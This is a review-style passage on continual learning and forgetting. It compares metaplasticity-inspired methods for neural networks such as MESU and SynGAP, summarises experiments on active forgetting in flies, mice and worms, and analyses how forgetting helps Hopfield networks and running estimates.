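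This drift sets a floor under plasticity. If the curvature stays at $k$, the uncertainty settles at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{Nk + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

With $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $N = 100$, $\sigma^2$ settles at about 0.01 for a weight with curvature 1 and returns to 1 for a weight with no curvature. The important weight learns about 100 times more slowly but does not stop learning. Without the forgetting terms, $\sigma^2$ would keep falling towards zero as training continued.

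Bonnet and colleagues tested this on 200 permuted MNIST tasks, with a network of only 50 hidden units and a window of five tasks. After the last task, MESU averaged 91.3% accuracy on the five most recent tasks. Online EWC scored 88.5% and synaptic intelligence 87.0%, although both were given the task boundaries. The comparison favours MESU because the five tasks scored are the same ones its window covers.

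Comparing MESU with FOO-VB Diagonal, an earlier method that follows nearly the same rule with an infinite window, isolates the effect of forgetting. By the end of the sequence, FOO-VB Diagonal reached only about 70% accuracy on each task it had just learned, while MESU stayed around 90% on recent tasks throughout. But averaged over all 200 tasks, FOO-VB Diagonal had the higher accuracy. Forgetting kept the network able to learn but made it lose some of what it knew, so whether forgetting is worthwhile depends on how much the old tasks still matter.

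The best window also depends on the network's width. Narrow networks did best on recent tasks with a window of about five tasks, and wider ones benefited from 20 or more.

Forgetting helped even when the data never changed. Bonnet and colleagues trained networks on MNIST for 1,000 passes and checked whether the networks' uncertainty could still separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Without forgetting, the standard deviations collapsed and the network became overconfident about both kinds of image. MESU, which includes forgetting, still separated them almost perfectly.

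They extended the CIFAR test of Zenke and colleagues, which uses photographs, from six tasks to 11. MESU had the best average accuracy and beat EWC and synaptic intelligence on eight of the 11 tasks. They then cut each task into 16 pieces and cycled through them, so the network kept switching tasks. EWC and synaptic intelligence, which recalculate importance at every switch, deteriorated sharply. MESU stayed ahead of ordinary training with Adam by 2 to 17 percentage points, depending on the task.

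In these tests, the learning rule was not given task boundaries, but the network had a separate set of ten outputs for each task, and Bonnet and colleagues used the correct task's set when they tested an image. This is the easier, task-incremental setting.

The ablations, tests that remove or vary one part of a method, focus on the window and the width of the network. They provide good evidence for the forgetting terms but less evidence on whether each weight needs its own uncertainty, because they include no counterpart to the random-protection control that Laborieux and colleagues ran. MESU also needs more computation than ordinary training because it repeatedly draws random weights, both to learn and to make predictions.

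### A mask on the gradients

Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, tackle the harder, class-incremental setting with a method called SynGAP. Each weight carries one extra number, $F_i$, a running average of its Fisher information, which the algorithm updates with every batch. SynGAP converts this number into a multiplier for the weight's next step:

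$$p_i = 1-\tanh\big(c\,(F_i+\lambda)\big)+\varepsilon, \qquad c = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\tau)}{\bar F+\lambda}$$

Here $\bar F$ is the average of $F_i$ over the whole network, and $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ are small constants that keep the calculation stable and prevent any weight from freezing completely. $\tau$ determines how strongly SynGAP protects a weight of average importance. With $\tau = 0.5$, and ignoring the small constants, such a weight takes half its normal step. A weight with four times the average importance takes about 2% of its normal step, and a weight with no importance takes the full step.

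Because importance is divided by the average, doubling the importance of every weight leaves the multipliers unchanged, so the network as a whole cannot lose its plasticity as tasks accumulate. The drawback is that protection is relative. An old task can lose its protection when other weights become more important, even if its own weights matter as much as before.

Aguilar and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and gave the networks no information about which task an image came from. They also used CORe50, a set of images of 50 household objects:

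| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 6.60% | 58.97% |
| Adam | 7.59% | 58.02% |
| EWC++ (an online form of EWC) | 6.80% | 40.51% |
| Experience replay | 17.60% | 67.22% |
| SynGAP | 27.28% | 68.65% |
| Joint training | 67.76% | 99.60% |

SynGAP scores four times as high as EWC++ on CIFAR-100, but the mask does not account for the whole difference, because SynGAP also uses replay. It keeps 20 images of each class in a buffer (2,000 of the 50,000 training images for CIFAR-100) and trains on them again alongside new ones. Replay lets the network compare old and new classes, which protecting weights cannot do.

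Experience replay is therefore the right baseline, and Aguilar and colleagues treat it as SynGAP without the mask. The mask improves on this baseline by 9.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.4 on CORe50, where the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. They don't report testing the mask without the buffer, so it is unclear whether the mask alone would protect anything.

A second ablation replaced the bounded mask with a penalty that grows in proportion to importance. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.7%, below the 17.6% of replay alone, so badly scaled protection can be worse than no protection, and the method needs the mask to be bounded. Shortening the memory of the running average also reduced accuracy, to 19.3%.

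It is less clear how much the mask reduces forgetting, which Aguilar and colleagues measure as the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy. The drop is 37.9 points for SynGAP. For experience replay, they report a drop of 48.6 points in the main results and 54.2 in the ablations, although the accuracy is 17.60% in both places.

They contrast SynGAP with Adam, which uses a record of past gradients to speed up learning. But Adam also takes smaller steps, relative to the gradient, for weights whose recent gradients have been large. Its record is short, and Adam scored barely better than plain gradient descent on CIFAR-100. A learning rate that depends on a weight's history therefore does not prevent forgetting by itself. The record also has to last and track the right thing. A version of SynGAP with the same multipliers shuffled among the weights would have directly tested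 whether it matters what the record tracks.

### Bundled synapses and whole-network control

Two neurons often connect through several synapses. In *Multi-Synaptic Cooperation*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) imitate this by giving each connection three parallel weights. They also scale each update by a factor that depends on an eligibility trace, a record of recent activity that rises with every signal and then decays. As the trace strengthens, the scaling factor rises above 1, falls to zero, rises again, and then drops to zero and stays there.

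Li and colleagues describe this factor as controlling both the size and the direction of the change, by analogy with potentiation and depression. But their update formula uses only the factor's absolute value, so the factor can enlarge, shrink or cancel an update but never reverse it. The three parallel weights also share one trace, so the rule cannot favour one weight over the others based on that weight's own history.

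The method does need to know the current task, both in training and at test. For each task it selects a subset of weights, and it then freezes them permanently. Freezing explains why the network forgets nothing. Three rival methods that give each task its own fixed weights forget nothing either. The biological features contribute something smaller:

| Version | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
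| Parallel weights and activity scaling | 77.37% | 75.03% |
| Activity scaling only | 77.03% | 73.81% |
| Parallel weights only | 76.81% | 73.78% |
| Neither | 76.34% | 72.59% |

Some of this gain comes from having more weights. With the total number of weights held equal, the method performed about the same as another method, WSN, on CIFAR-100 (76.40% against 76.47%) and still scored two points higher on TinyImageNet, a larger image benchmark.

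Consolidation could also act on whole neurons. When a neuron became important to a memory, all its synapses might become harder to change at once, just as a single BCM threshold applies to every synapse on a neuron. An artificial version would need to store only one value per unit instead of one per weight. But it would make every weight entering a protected unit harder to change, including those that no old task needs. None of the methods above tests this idea, since each keeps a separate record for each connection.

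Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, do regulate whole units, though for a different purpose. Their inspiration is neuromodulation, in which chemicals released across wide areas of the brain alter how neurons respond and learn. A small controller network receives the current input along with a summary of every unit's position and recent activity. It then sets four numbers for each unit. Two of them mix the unit's weights from a fast network, $\theta$, with those from a slow network, $\phi$:

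$$w = a\,\theta + b\,\phi, \qquad \phi \leftarrow \beta\phi + (1-\beta)\theta$$

Because $\beta$ is close to 1, $\phi$ is a long-term average of the fast weights. The other two numbers adjust how the unit responds to negative totals and add a constant to its output. Ordinary backpropagation trains the fast network and the controller together, without task boundaries.

NeuMoSync has no explicit learning rate for each weight, but it changes plasticity indirectly. By the chain rule, the slope for a fast weight $\theta$ is $a$ times the slope for $w$. If the controller sets $a$ to 0.1, the fast weights receive a tenth of the usual learning signal, but they also contribute a tenth as much to the unit's current behaviour. The controller therefore cannot protect a fast weight from change without also reducing its influence. In the metaplasticity that Abraham and Bear described, by contrast, strength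 and plasticity can change separately.

Razavi Rohani and colleagues mainly address loss of plasticity. In some tests, networks had to memorise arbitrary image labels that changed with every task. Methods that reset idle units kept performance steady but low, while NeuMoSync reached much higher accuracy. NeuMoSync's controller made up 5–8% of all parameters in the smaller networks. They conclude from their ablations that the controller works only if it applies the same parameters to every unit, and that its particular architecture matters less.

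### How closely the rules match biology

Measured metaplasticity often depends on the direction of the synaptic change. In the visual cortex of rats kept in the dark, LTP increased while LTD decreased. A single learning rate cannot reproduce this because it scales changes in both directions together. SynGAP's mask and MESU's $\sigma^2$ do the same, as does the activity scaling of Li and colleagues once the absolute value has removed the sign.

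The binarised network does distinguish the two directions, since it resists only changes that oppose the current weight. This partly fits the results of Wiegert and colleagues, but their synapses resisted LTD even after returning to their starting strength. A binary weight that flips to +1 and back to −1 ends up with a hidden weight near zero, so it retains almost no trace of the episode. The beaker model can retain a trace in its hidden levels, so the agents of Kaplanis and colleagues match the results better on this point, although nobody has measured such levels in a real synapse.

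Of these rules, MESU has the closest connection to biological data, though the connection is indirect and runs through another model. Aitchison and colleagues turned the idea that synapses track their own uncertainty into a learning rule, and Bonnet and colleagues report that its predictions agree with some measured changes in synaptic responses. Its equations closely resemble MESU's. In both, the variance scales each update, and the mean and variance drift back towards fixed starting values. In Aitchison's model the mean drifts back at a constant rate, whereas in MESU it drifts back more slowly when the variance is smaller. An experiment could distinguish the two by checking whether synapses with steadier responses also lose their changes more slowly.

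SynGAP's link to biology is much looser. Its measure of importance comes from statistics, and its mask is needed for numerical stability. SynGAP resembles a synapse only in that past learning affects the size of the next change, which is also true of Adam.

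## How brains actively forget

MESU forgets because its designers added terms that gradually reduce the influence of old evidence. Animals may have evolved processes that similarly weaken old memories, but this is hard to show because an animal can fail a memory test for other reasons. It may never have learned the task well. Its memory may have decayed passively as the molecules at its synapses broke down, or later learning may have interfered with it. The memory may also be intact but need a better cue.

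### What counts as evidence

In *Neural, Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Active Forgetting*, Medina (2018) sets two main tests for a process of active forgetting. Blocking the process should make a memory last longer, and stimulating it should make the animal forget. These treatments must not change how well the memory forms, so Medina prefers experiments on memories that have already consolidated.

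That last condition matters because a treatment can raise later memory scores by improving learning, without affecting forgetting. Suppose untreated animals score 40 right after training and 20 a day later, while treated animals score 60 and 30. The treated animals remember more on the second day, but both groups have lost half of what they learned.

Other experiments show only that memories need upkeep. For example, blocking protein synthesis in a rodent's hippocampus several hours after training makes a fear memory fade early. Because the memory could fade passively once upkeep stops, Medina counts these results as indirect evidence of active forgetting.

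Interference is harder to classify. *Roles of Rac1-Dependent Intrinsic Forgetting in Memory-Related Brain Disorders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts it as active forgetting, alongside "intrinsic" forgetting, in which the brain erodes a memory by itself. The two are hard to separate in experiments because an animal keeps having new experiences between training and test, and these can cause interference.

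The best-supported cases in Medina's review include these:

| Process | Animal and memory | Effect of blocking it | Effect of stimulating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rac1, a signalling protein | Fly, odour paired with shock | Lasts over a day instead of a few hours | Faster forgetting |
| DAMB, a dopamine receptor | Fly, odour paired with shock | Lasts up to a day | Not tested |
| Rac1 | Mouse, familiar object | Lasts up to 5 days instead of 1 to 3 | Lasts less than a day |
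| Dopamine receptors in the hippocampus | Rat, place paired with cocaine | Lasts up to 14 days | Faster forgetting |
| Growth of new neurons | Mouse, several tasks | Lasts up to 6 weeks | Faster forgetting |

### Rac1

Much of the evidence comes from fruit flies. In the standard test, flies smell one odour while receiving electric shocks, then a different odour without shocks. Later they choose between two arms of a maze, each containing one of the odours. Flies store the association between odour and shock in a brain structure called the mushroom body, where cells that respond to odours form synapses onto output neurons that promote approach or avoidance. Training weakens the synapses between the cells that respond to the shock-paired odour and an output neuron that promotes approach, so the fly avoids that odour.

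In 2010 Shuai and colleagues blocked the protein Rac1 in the mushroom bodies of flies by using temperature to switch on a defective form of it. A memory that usually fades within hours then lasted more than a day. Stimulating Rac1 made the memory fade faster. Rac1 helps control the protein skeleton that gives a synapse its shape, which suggests that forgetting involves physically rebuilding the synapse.

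Cervantes-Sandoval, Davis and Berry (2020), in *Rac1 Impairs Forgetting-Induced Cellular Plasticity in Mushroom Body Output Neurons*, observed this in living flies. They paired an odour with four shocks over 20 seconds and recorded the approach-promoting neuron. Five minutes later, the neuron barely responded to the odour, but after 15 minutes its response no longer differed significantly from its level before training. Twelve extra shocks soon after training also restored the response, as did retraining the flies with the odours swapped.

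In flies with the defective Rac1, training weakened the response just as much, but the response recovered poorly over the next half hour. This comes close to meeting Medina's tests, because the change formed normally and only its reversal was impaired. The groups were small, at around eight flies each, and the defective Rac1 also slightly weakened responses to the odour that was not paired with shocks. The experiment also shows that forgetting can involve strengthening a synapse, because here it reversed a weakening caused by learning.

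Results in rodents are more mixed. Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that Rac1 controls how long mice remember an object, but changing its activity did not affect how long they remembered two kinds of fear training. Another group found that blocking Rac1 in rats immediately after fear training improved memory one and seven days later, but the treatment may have helped the memory form rather than slowed forgetting.

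In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) gave mice a Rac1 inhibitor just after the mice had explored an object. Two weeks later, treated mice still recognised the object, but untreated mice did not. The inhibitor did not improve recognition at 24 hours, so it probably slowed forgetting rather than strengthening the original memory.

### Dopamine after learning

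Dopamine is a chemical messenger best known for its role in learning from reward and punishment. In flies, dopamine neurons signal the shock during training. In 2012 Berry and colleagues found that some of these neurons stay active afterwards and weaken the new memory. Blocking them after training preserved the memory, while activating them caused forgetting, even of memories that had consolidated. Learning depends mainly on one dopamine receptor, dDA1, and forgetting on another, DAMB. Signals from DAMB reach Rac1 through a chain of proteins.

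Dopamine's effect on a synapse may depend on timing. Cervantes-Sandoval and colleagues describe a model in which dopamine that arrives with an odour changes the synapse, and dopamine that arrives without the odour reverses the change. The dopamine neurons are active when a fly moves and quiet when it rests, so sleep after learning protects the memory and arousing the fly speeds up forgetting.

In rats, dopamine can cause forgetting or make memories last longer, depending on the kind of memory, so it is not a general signal to forget in mammals. Blocking dopamine receptors in the hippocampus after a single training session made rats remember for longer which place they had associated with cocaine. Stimulating one type of receptor, D5, made them forget a stronger memory of the same kind. But with unpleasant memories, stimulating a related receptor, D1, extended a memory from a couple of days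 to more than two weeks, and blocking these receptors caused forgetting.

Experiments on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* contradict each other on whether dopamine speeds up or slows down forgetting. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Short‐Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*, McMillen, Minervini and colleagues (2025) gave worms food together with butanone, which made the worms more attracted to its odour. Normal worms lost this extra attraction after about half an hour, while mutants with very little dopamine kept it for at least two hours. However, Raj and Thekkuveettil (2022) found that worms with a mutation in the same gene learned worse and forgot faster.

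The worms in the 2022 experiment learned in freshly added liquid, while McMillen and colleagues' worms learned on plates where the bacteria had already dried. Dopamine affects how worms swim, so the liquid could have changed the result. Muralidhara and Hardege (2025) also consider this a possible explanation in *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*. Running both procedures side by side in one laboratory would test this.

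The results of McMillen and colleagues have other weaknesses. Their dopamine-deficient worms learned slightly better than normal ones, so a stronger initial memory could explain part of the difference. Worms that could not clear dopamine from their synapses also remembered somewhat longer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine causes forgetting. Removing two dopamine receptors together prolonged memory, but removing those two and a third did not. The worm evidence adds little support to the findings in flies until someone resolves these conflicts.

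### Receptors, new neurons, microglia and sleep

AMPA receptors carry most of the fast signal at an excitatory synapse, and neurons can pull them back inside the cell. In 2016 Migues and colleagues blocked the removal of one kind of AMPA receptor from synapses in the hippocampus of rodents. The animals then kept memories they would normally have lost, both of object locations and of a place where they had found food. The treatment did not change how these memories formed. According to Medina, nobody had yet shown that forcing these receptors out of the synapse makes an animal forget a consolidated memory.

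Forgetting over weeks may involve the growth of new neurons, which continues in the hippocampus of adult rodents. The connections these neurons form may disrupt the circuits that hold older memories. Running increases the growth of new neurons, and Akers and colleagues reported in 2014, and Epp and colleagues in 2016, that mice forgot more if they had a running wheel for several weeks after training. Reducing this growth after training in a water maze made mice forget less. The same process might explain why people remember so little of their first three or four years, when new neurons form quickly.

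Running also changes much else in the brain, and growing more new neurons evidently doesn't guarantee more forgetting. In 2016 Kodali and colleagues found that rats remembered the location of a hidden platform just as well after weeks of running, even though they had grown more new neurons. O'Leary and colleagues kept mice in large cages with toys, which also increased the growth of new neurons. These mice still recognised a familiar object after two weeks, when mice in ordinary cages had forgotten it. The toys may have acted as reminders and masked any forgetting that the new neurons caused.

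Microglia, the brain's immune cells, can engulf synapses, as they do when pruning connections in the developing brain. In 2020 Chao Wang and colleagues trained mice to fear a chamber and found that removing their microglia afterwards reduced forgetting over the following weeks. Forgetting also decreased when the researchers protected only the neurons that had been active during training, by shielding them from complement, a group of immune proteins that mark synapses for removal. This second result makes it less likely that the first was a side effect of removing all the microglia.

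Researchers disagree about whether sleep contributes to forgetting. Tononi and Cirelli proposed that synapses grow stronger overall while an animal is awake and that sleep scales them back down, which would save energy and weaken unimportant memory traces. In 2017 they and their colleagues reported that the contact area of synapses in the mouse cortex was about 18% smaller after sleep than after time awake, although the largest synapses did not shrink. But in 2014 Guang Yang and colleagues had found that sleep after motor training helped mice form new dendritic spines. Both findings could be true if synapses shrink on average while a few grow. Neither shows that the shrinkage causes forgetting, and in flies sleep protects memories.

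### Erased or out of reach?

Neuroscientists call the neurons and synaptic changes that store a particular memory its engram. In *Forgetting as a form of adaptive engram cell plasticity*, Ryan and Frankland (2022) propose that all forgetting involves circuits being rewired so that ordinary cues can no longer activate these neurons. They suggest that the brain adjusts this access when its expectations don't match the world. Forgetting would then be a form of learning that is often reversible.

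O'Leary and colleagues tested this in mice, which spend more time exploring an unfamiliar object than a familiar one. The researchers used a genetic label to mark neurons in the hippocampus that were active when the mice first met an object. The mice recognised the object a day later but not two weeks later, when fewer of the labelled neurons became active during the test. These neurons also had fewer and smaller dendritic spines.

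The memory still existed, however. When the researchers used light to activate the labelled neurons for three minutes just before the test, mice that should have forgotten the object recognised it. A natural reminder, five minutes with the original objects, also restored recognition an hour later, although mice whose only training was those five minutes showed no memory.

Experience could speed up forgetting too. Mice that repeatedly returned to the training box and found it empty no longer preferred the new object after a week. Silencing the labelled neurons during these visits prevented the change. O'Leary and colleagues acknowledge that the mice may have remembered the old object but found it interesting again because it reappeared after several visits to an empty box. These mice did explore both objects more than the control mice did.

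They describe their results with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of learning:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $V$ is the strength of the link between the object and the box, $r$ is 1 if the object appears and 0 if it does not, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. For mice in ordinary cages, the best-fitting rate when the object was missing was 0.07, so the link lost 7% of its strength each time and fell by half after about ten absences. For mice given the Rac1 inhibitor, the rate was only 0.01.

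The model shows that learning could produce these forgetting curves, but it doesn't rule out other causes. When $r$ is always 0, the rule shrinks $V$ by the same fraction at every step, just as passive decay at a constant rate would. O'Leary and colleagues compared their model only with one that assumed random forgetting rates. The experiments with reminders and empty boxes are better evidence that experience controls forgetting.

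Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, agrees that forgotten memories often survive but rejects the idea that weakened synapses make them inaccessible. The argument starts from a 2015 experiment in which Ryan and colleagues trained mice to fear something, then gave them a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The drug prevented the usual strengthening of synapses between engram neurons. The mice appeared to have lost the memory, but directly activating those neurons brought the fear back. If a memory can survive without strengthened synapses, weakening them need not cause forgetting.

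Gisquet-Verrier compares stronger synapses to muscles, which grow with exercise but do not store the movement. In some experiments, animals given an amnesia-inducing drug recovered the memory when they received the same drug again just before the test. This suggests that the drug had made the memory depend on the brain's state during training. Forgetting can also come and go within minutes, which seems too fast for circuits to rewire.

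The speed of recovery is a good argument against any theory that requires spines to regrow before a memory can return. It is a less effective argument against Ryan and Frankland's broader claim, because weakened synapses might make an ordinary cue less likely to activate the engram while a strong cue, or a flash of light, still activates it. The loss of spines that O'Leary and colleagues measured fits this explanation, but they did not show that the loss caused the forgetting.

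### Forgotten memories in flies

The clearest evidence for hidden memories now comes from flies. In *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026) trained flies once with an odour and shocks. A day later, the flies no longer avoided the odour. The researchers then returned them to the training chamber and presented the odour two or three times, for a minute each, without shocks. The flies avoided it again, and after three reminders they did so as strongly as just after training. Reminders worked even a week later. Flies that had never been shocked did not start avoiding the odour, so the reminders were not teaching them something new.

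Reminders failed if the lighting differed from training or the chamber's electric grid was missing, though changing the temperature had no effect. Recovering the memory also required a particular pair of dopamine neurons. Activating them made reminders work even in a chamber that didn't match the one used in training, but only in trained flies.

Yang and colleagues then found a memory trace in the approach-promoting neuron that Cervantes-Sandoval and colleagues had studied, which responded less to the odour just after training. This trace disappeared within two hours. By six hours, a different output neuron, which does not normally drive approach or avoidance, had begun to respond less to the odour. After the reminders, the trace returned in the approach-promoting neuron and was no longer detectable in the neutral one. Blocking the neutral neurons while untrained flies smelled an odour made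 the flies avoid it later.

These recordings reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Cervantes-Sandoval and colleagues concluded that some forgetting erases the changes that learning makes. This happened in the neuron they recorded, but the fly had kept the information elsewhere. The loss of a trace in one part of the brain therefore doesn't show that the memory is gone.

The hidden memory differs from what the flies first learned. Reminding flies of the odour that had *not* come with shocks made them avoid that odour instead. An odour absent from training had no such effect. These false memories depended on different dopamine neurons from those needed to recover the true ones. Yang and colleagues argue that flies reconstruct a memory from what they have stored and what they have just experienced. The recordings come from about six hours after training, so they do not show where the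 memory is after a week.

Hidden memories do not seem to last forever. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten memory storage and retrieval in Drosophila*, trained flies with 90-volt shocks and later reminded them with 30-volt shocks, which taught untrained flies little or nothing. The reminder brought the memory back after two, six and eight days, but not after 20. By then the memory may have disappeared or needed a stronger reminder. Their results also place the hidden trace in different cells. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they could not recover the memory with the odour alone, so the two laboratories may have studied somewhat different memories.

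### A memory that may be gone

When a sound stops predicting a reward, an animal gradually stops responding to it, a process called extinction. Extinction usually leaves the memory in place, which is why the animal relearns the link much faster than it first learned it. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that presenting the reward without the sound can remove the memory itself.

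The method comes from a theory about what animals store. Instead of remembering how often a reward follows a cue, an animal might remember how often the cue came before a reward. It could then work out what to expect:

$$P(\text{reward follows cue}) = P(\text{cue came before reward}) \times \frac{\text{rate of rewards}}{\text{rate of cues}}$$

Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and receives 50 rewards, each preceded by a tone. The stored value, which is the fraction of rewards preceded by a tone, is 1, so the animal expects a reward after $1 \times 50/100$, or half, of the tones. If the rewards stop, the reward rate and the expectation fall to zero, but the stored value remains 1, so the old expectation can return as soon as rewards do. If the animal instead receives rewards without tones, the stored value falls, and the animal has to learn the link between tone and reward again.

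Jeong and colleagues trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half of the time. For some mice, they then played only tone A, without sugar. For others, they mixed unrewarded A tones with B tones that still brought sugar. Next, they stopped rewarding both tones until the mice no longer responded, and finally they restored the original rewards. The mice that had first heard unrewarded tone A alone all relearned to respond to it, within a few trials. Of the mice that had still received sugar after tone B, 40% never relearned tone A, and the rest relearned it as slowly as they had first learned it.

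Dopamine was necessary for this effect. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B, the mice later relearned tone A quickly. This resembles Medina's first test because blocking a process preserved a memory that had formed normally. But this process requires new experience, unlike the continuing erosion of memory in flies.

According to a rival theory, animals keep the old memory because they treat extinction as a separate situation with its own rules. Playing tones A and B together might have made extinction feel like the original training and so led the mice to overwrite the original memory. To test this, Jeong and colleagues gave another group five daily sessions of tone A without sugar, then sessions with only tone B and its rewards. The rival theory predicts that these mice would relearn tone A quickly, but they relearned it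 slowly, even though the tone B rewards came more than two days after they had stopped responding to tone A. Similar procedures worked with alcohol rewards and electric shocks.

Slow relearning does not prove that the memory was erased. If the mice had only lost the memory, they should have learned as well as beginners, but 40% never learned at all. Something they retained seems to have held them back. They may have learned that tone A was irrelevant even when rewards were available, and that new memory could have hidden the old one. Jeong and colleagues suggest that mice that have unlearned a link may hesitate to act on it again.

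They did not try to bring the memory back by activating its engram, as O'Leary and colleagues did to reveal hidden memories in mice. Behaviour alone cannot prove that a memory has been erased, because a better reminder might still bring it back. The case for erasure would be stronger if relearning was slow, activating the engram failed to restore the memory, and the trace was gone from everywhere researchers had previously found it.

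### Interference in the first hours

A memory may also change before it has fully formed. In *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, An, Yang and Wang (2026) taught mice the locations of two objects, then let them explore a new chamber full of toys for 30 minutes. Mice that explored the chamber within two hours of learning had forgotten the locations the next day. Exploring four hours after learning, before learning, or for only ten minutes did not cause forgetting. A drug that blocks protein synthesis also prevented the memory when given one hour after learning, but not when given four hours after.

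The researchers recorded neurons in the hippocampus and mapped which pairs were active together, a pattern they call a coactivity network. In mice that rested in their home cages, about 48% of the pairs from training were active together again at the test. The share was lower in mice that had explored the chamber half an hour after learning. In these mice, neurons that had responded to the toys were among the best connected in the network at the test. In mice that explored four hours after learning, these neurons stayed on the network's periphery.

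Silencing the hippocampus while the mice explored prevented the forgetting, although the mice still moved about and handled the toys normally. The forgetting therefore depended on neural activity, not just the passage of time. An and colleagues argue that exploration disrupts the memory as it stabilises, rather than merely making it harder to retrieve.

Their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they did not try reminders or reactivate the original neurons. In O'Leary and colleagues' study, mice also reactivated fewer engram neurons after forgetting, yet their memory could be recovered. By Medina's standard, anything that acts while a memory is forming could also be a failure of consolidation rather than forgetting. The experiment still suggests that researchers should look at which neurons are active together as well as how many are reactivated. A measure based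 on these networks was about 71% accurate at distinguishing mice that remembered from mice that forgot.

### What decides which memories go?

None of these experiments shows how a brain chooses what to forget. In flies, the dopamine neurons that erode new memories respond to how much the fly moves, which is a poor guide to whether a memory is worth keeping. Medina suggests that important events may strengthen consolidation, weaken forgetting, or both. If so, the brain may erode all recent memories and protect the important ones, rather than select which ones to forget.

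Medina describes experiments in which visiting a new place made a weak fear memory last longer in rats but made a strong one fade sooner. The tagging and capture theory could explain how novelty preserves a weak memory, by supplying proteins to recently tagged synapses, but not why it harms a strong one.

Failed expectations are a more selective signal because they concern a particular object or place. Ryan and Frankland's theory depends on them, and the experiment in which mice returned to an empty box offers some support. But nobody has shown how such a signal would reach the right engram, or whether it works through Rac1, receptor removal or another mechanism.

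To test directly whether the brain selects what to forget, researchers could give animals two equally strong memories and then make only one of them useless. If the brain does select, the useless memory should fade faster, and blocking the proposed forgetting process should remove the difference. If blocking it prolonged both memories equally, the difference would have to come from whatever protects the useful one.

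## Why forgetting could help a learner

If animals evolved processes that erode their memories, forgetting probably has some benefit. Researchers have proposed that it makes room for new memories, keeps behaviour up to date in a changing world, or removes details that don't apply to new situations. Each of these benefits would require a different kind of forgetting, so evidence for one doesn't support the others.

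### Room for new memories

The capacity argument works best for the Hopfield network. Each of its $N$ units is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is a pattern of these states. After storing $p$ patterns, the weight between units $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{(1)}x_j^{(1)} + x_i^{(2)}x_j^{(2)} + \dots + x_i^{(p)}x_j^{(p)}}{N}$$

where $x_i^{(k)}$ is the state of unit $i$ in pattern $k$. Units that agree in a pattern gain a stronger connection, and units that disagree gain a weaker one. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy. Each unit in turn adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative, until nothing changes.

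The pattern being recalled pushes each unit towards the correct state with a signal of 1. The other patterns add random noise with a variance of about $p/N$, the number of patterns divided by the number of units. With 138 patterns in 1,000 units, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37, enough to push about four units the wrong way. Those errors add more noise, and beyond about 0.138 patterns per unit they spread until the network's state no longer resembles the pattern. Every pattern has the same signal and the same amount of noise, so recall fails for all of them at once.

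Fading prevents the collapse. If the network multiplies every weight by 0.99 before it adds each new pattern, the noise levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.22. If recall needs the same signal-to-noise ratio as before, a pattern can be recalled until its signal falls to 0.6, which takes about 50 later patterns.

Giorgio Parisi found in 1986 that limiting the size of the weights has a similar effect. *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) analyses this version, in which each new pattern moves every weight one step up or down, but no weight can pass the limit. With 1,000 units, the best limit is about 11 steps from zero, and the network can retrieve roughly the last 40 patterns. A looser limit preserves traces for longer but lets more noise build up. With a limit of about 24 steps, the network can no longer retrieve anything.

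Both remedies leave the network with far fewer usable memories than the 138 it could hold just before collapsing. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) describes this substantial loss of capacity as a drawback of all such models.

An overloaded Hopfield network fails at recall because every old pattern is still in its weights at full strength. Zenke and Laborieux point out that overwriting solves this problem but causes catastrophic forgetting in deep networks. Lepre calls the two failures closely related, but a remedy for one could make the other worse.

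Hopfield networks, like deep networks, can lose old memories when trained on new patterns. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) describes an 81-unit network that learned one set of patterns, then abruptly lost an old memory while training on another set.

Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, doubt that brains forget because they run out of space. A human brain has 80 to 90 billion neurons. If a tenth of them stored memories as a Hopfield network does, they could hold about a billion memories. But this estimate assumes that each of those neurons connects to all the others, which would require hundreds of thousands of times more synapses than the roughly $10^{14}$ in the whole brain. Space could therefore be more limited than Richards and Frankland suggest.

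Even so, a shortage of space would not explain why animals need a dedicated forgetting process, because in Parisi's network new learning pushes out old memories without one.

### Keeping up with change

Old information can mislead a learner when the world changes, even if there is plenty of room to store it. A running average shows how forgetting helps. Suppose a learner tracks a hidden quantity through noisy observations. After each observation $y$, it updates its estimate $m$:

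$$m \leftarrow m + a\,(y-m)$$

With a step size $a$ of 0.1, each new observation gets a tenth of the total weight, and the influence of every older one shrinks by a tenth. Larger steps therefore forget faster. If the quantity drifts randomly with variance $d$ per step and the observations have noise variance $s$, the error variance settles at

$$\frac{(1-a)^2 d + a^2 s}{a\,(2-a)}$$

The term with $d$ comes from lagging behind the drift, and the term with $s$ comes from reacting to noise. For $s = 1$, the results are:

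| Method | Error variance with drift ($d = 0.01$) | Error variance without drift |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Step size 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.053 |
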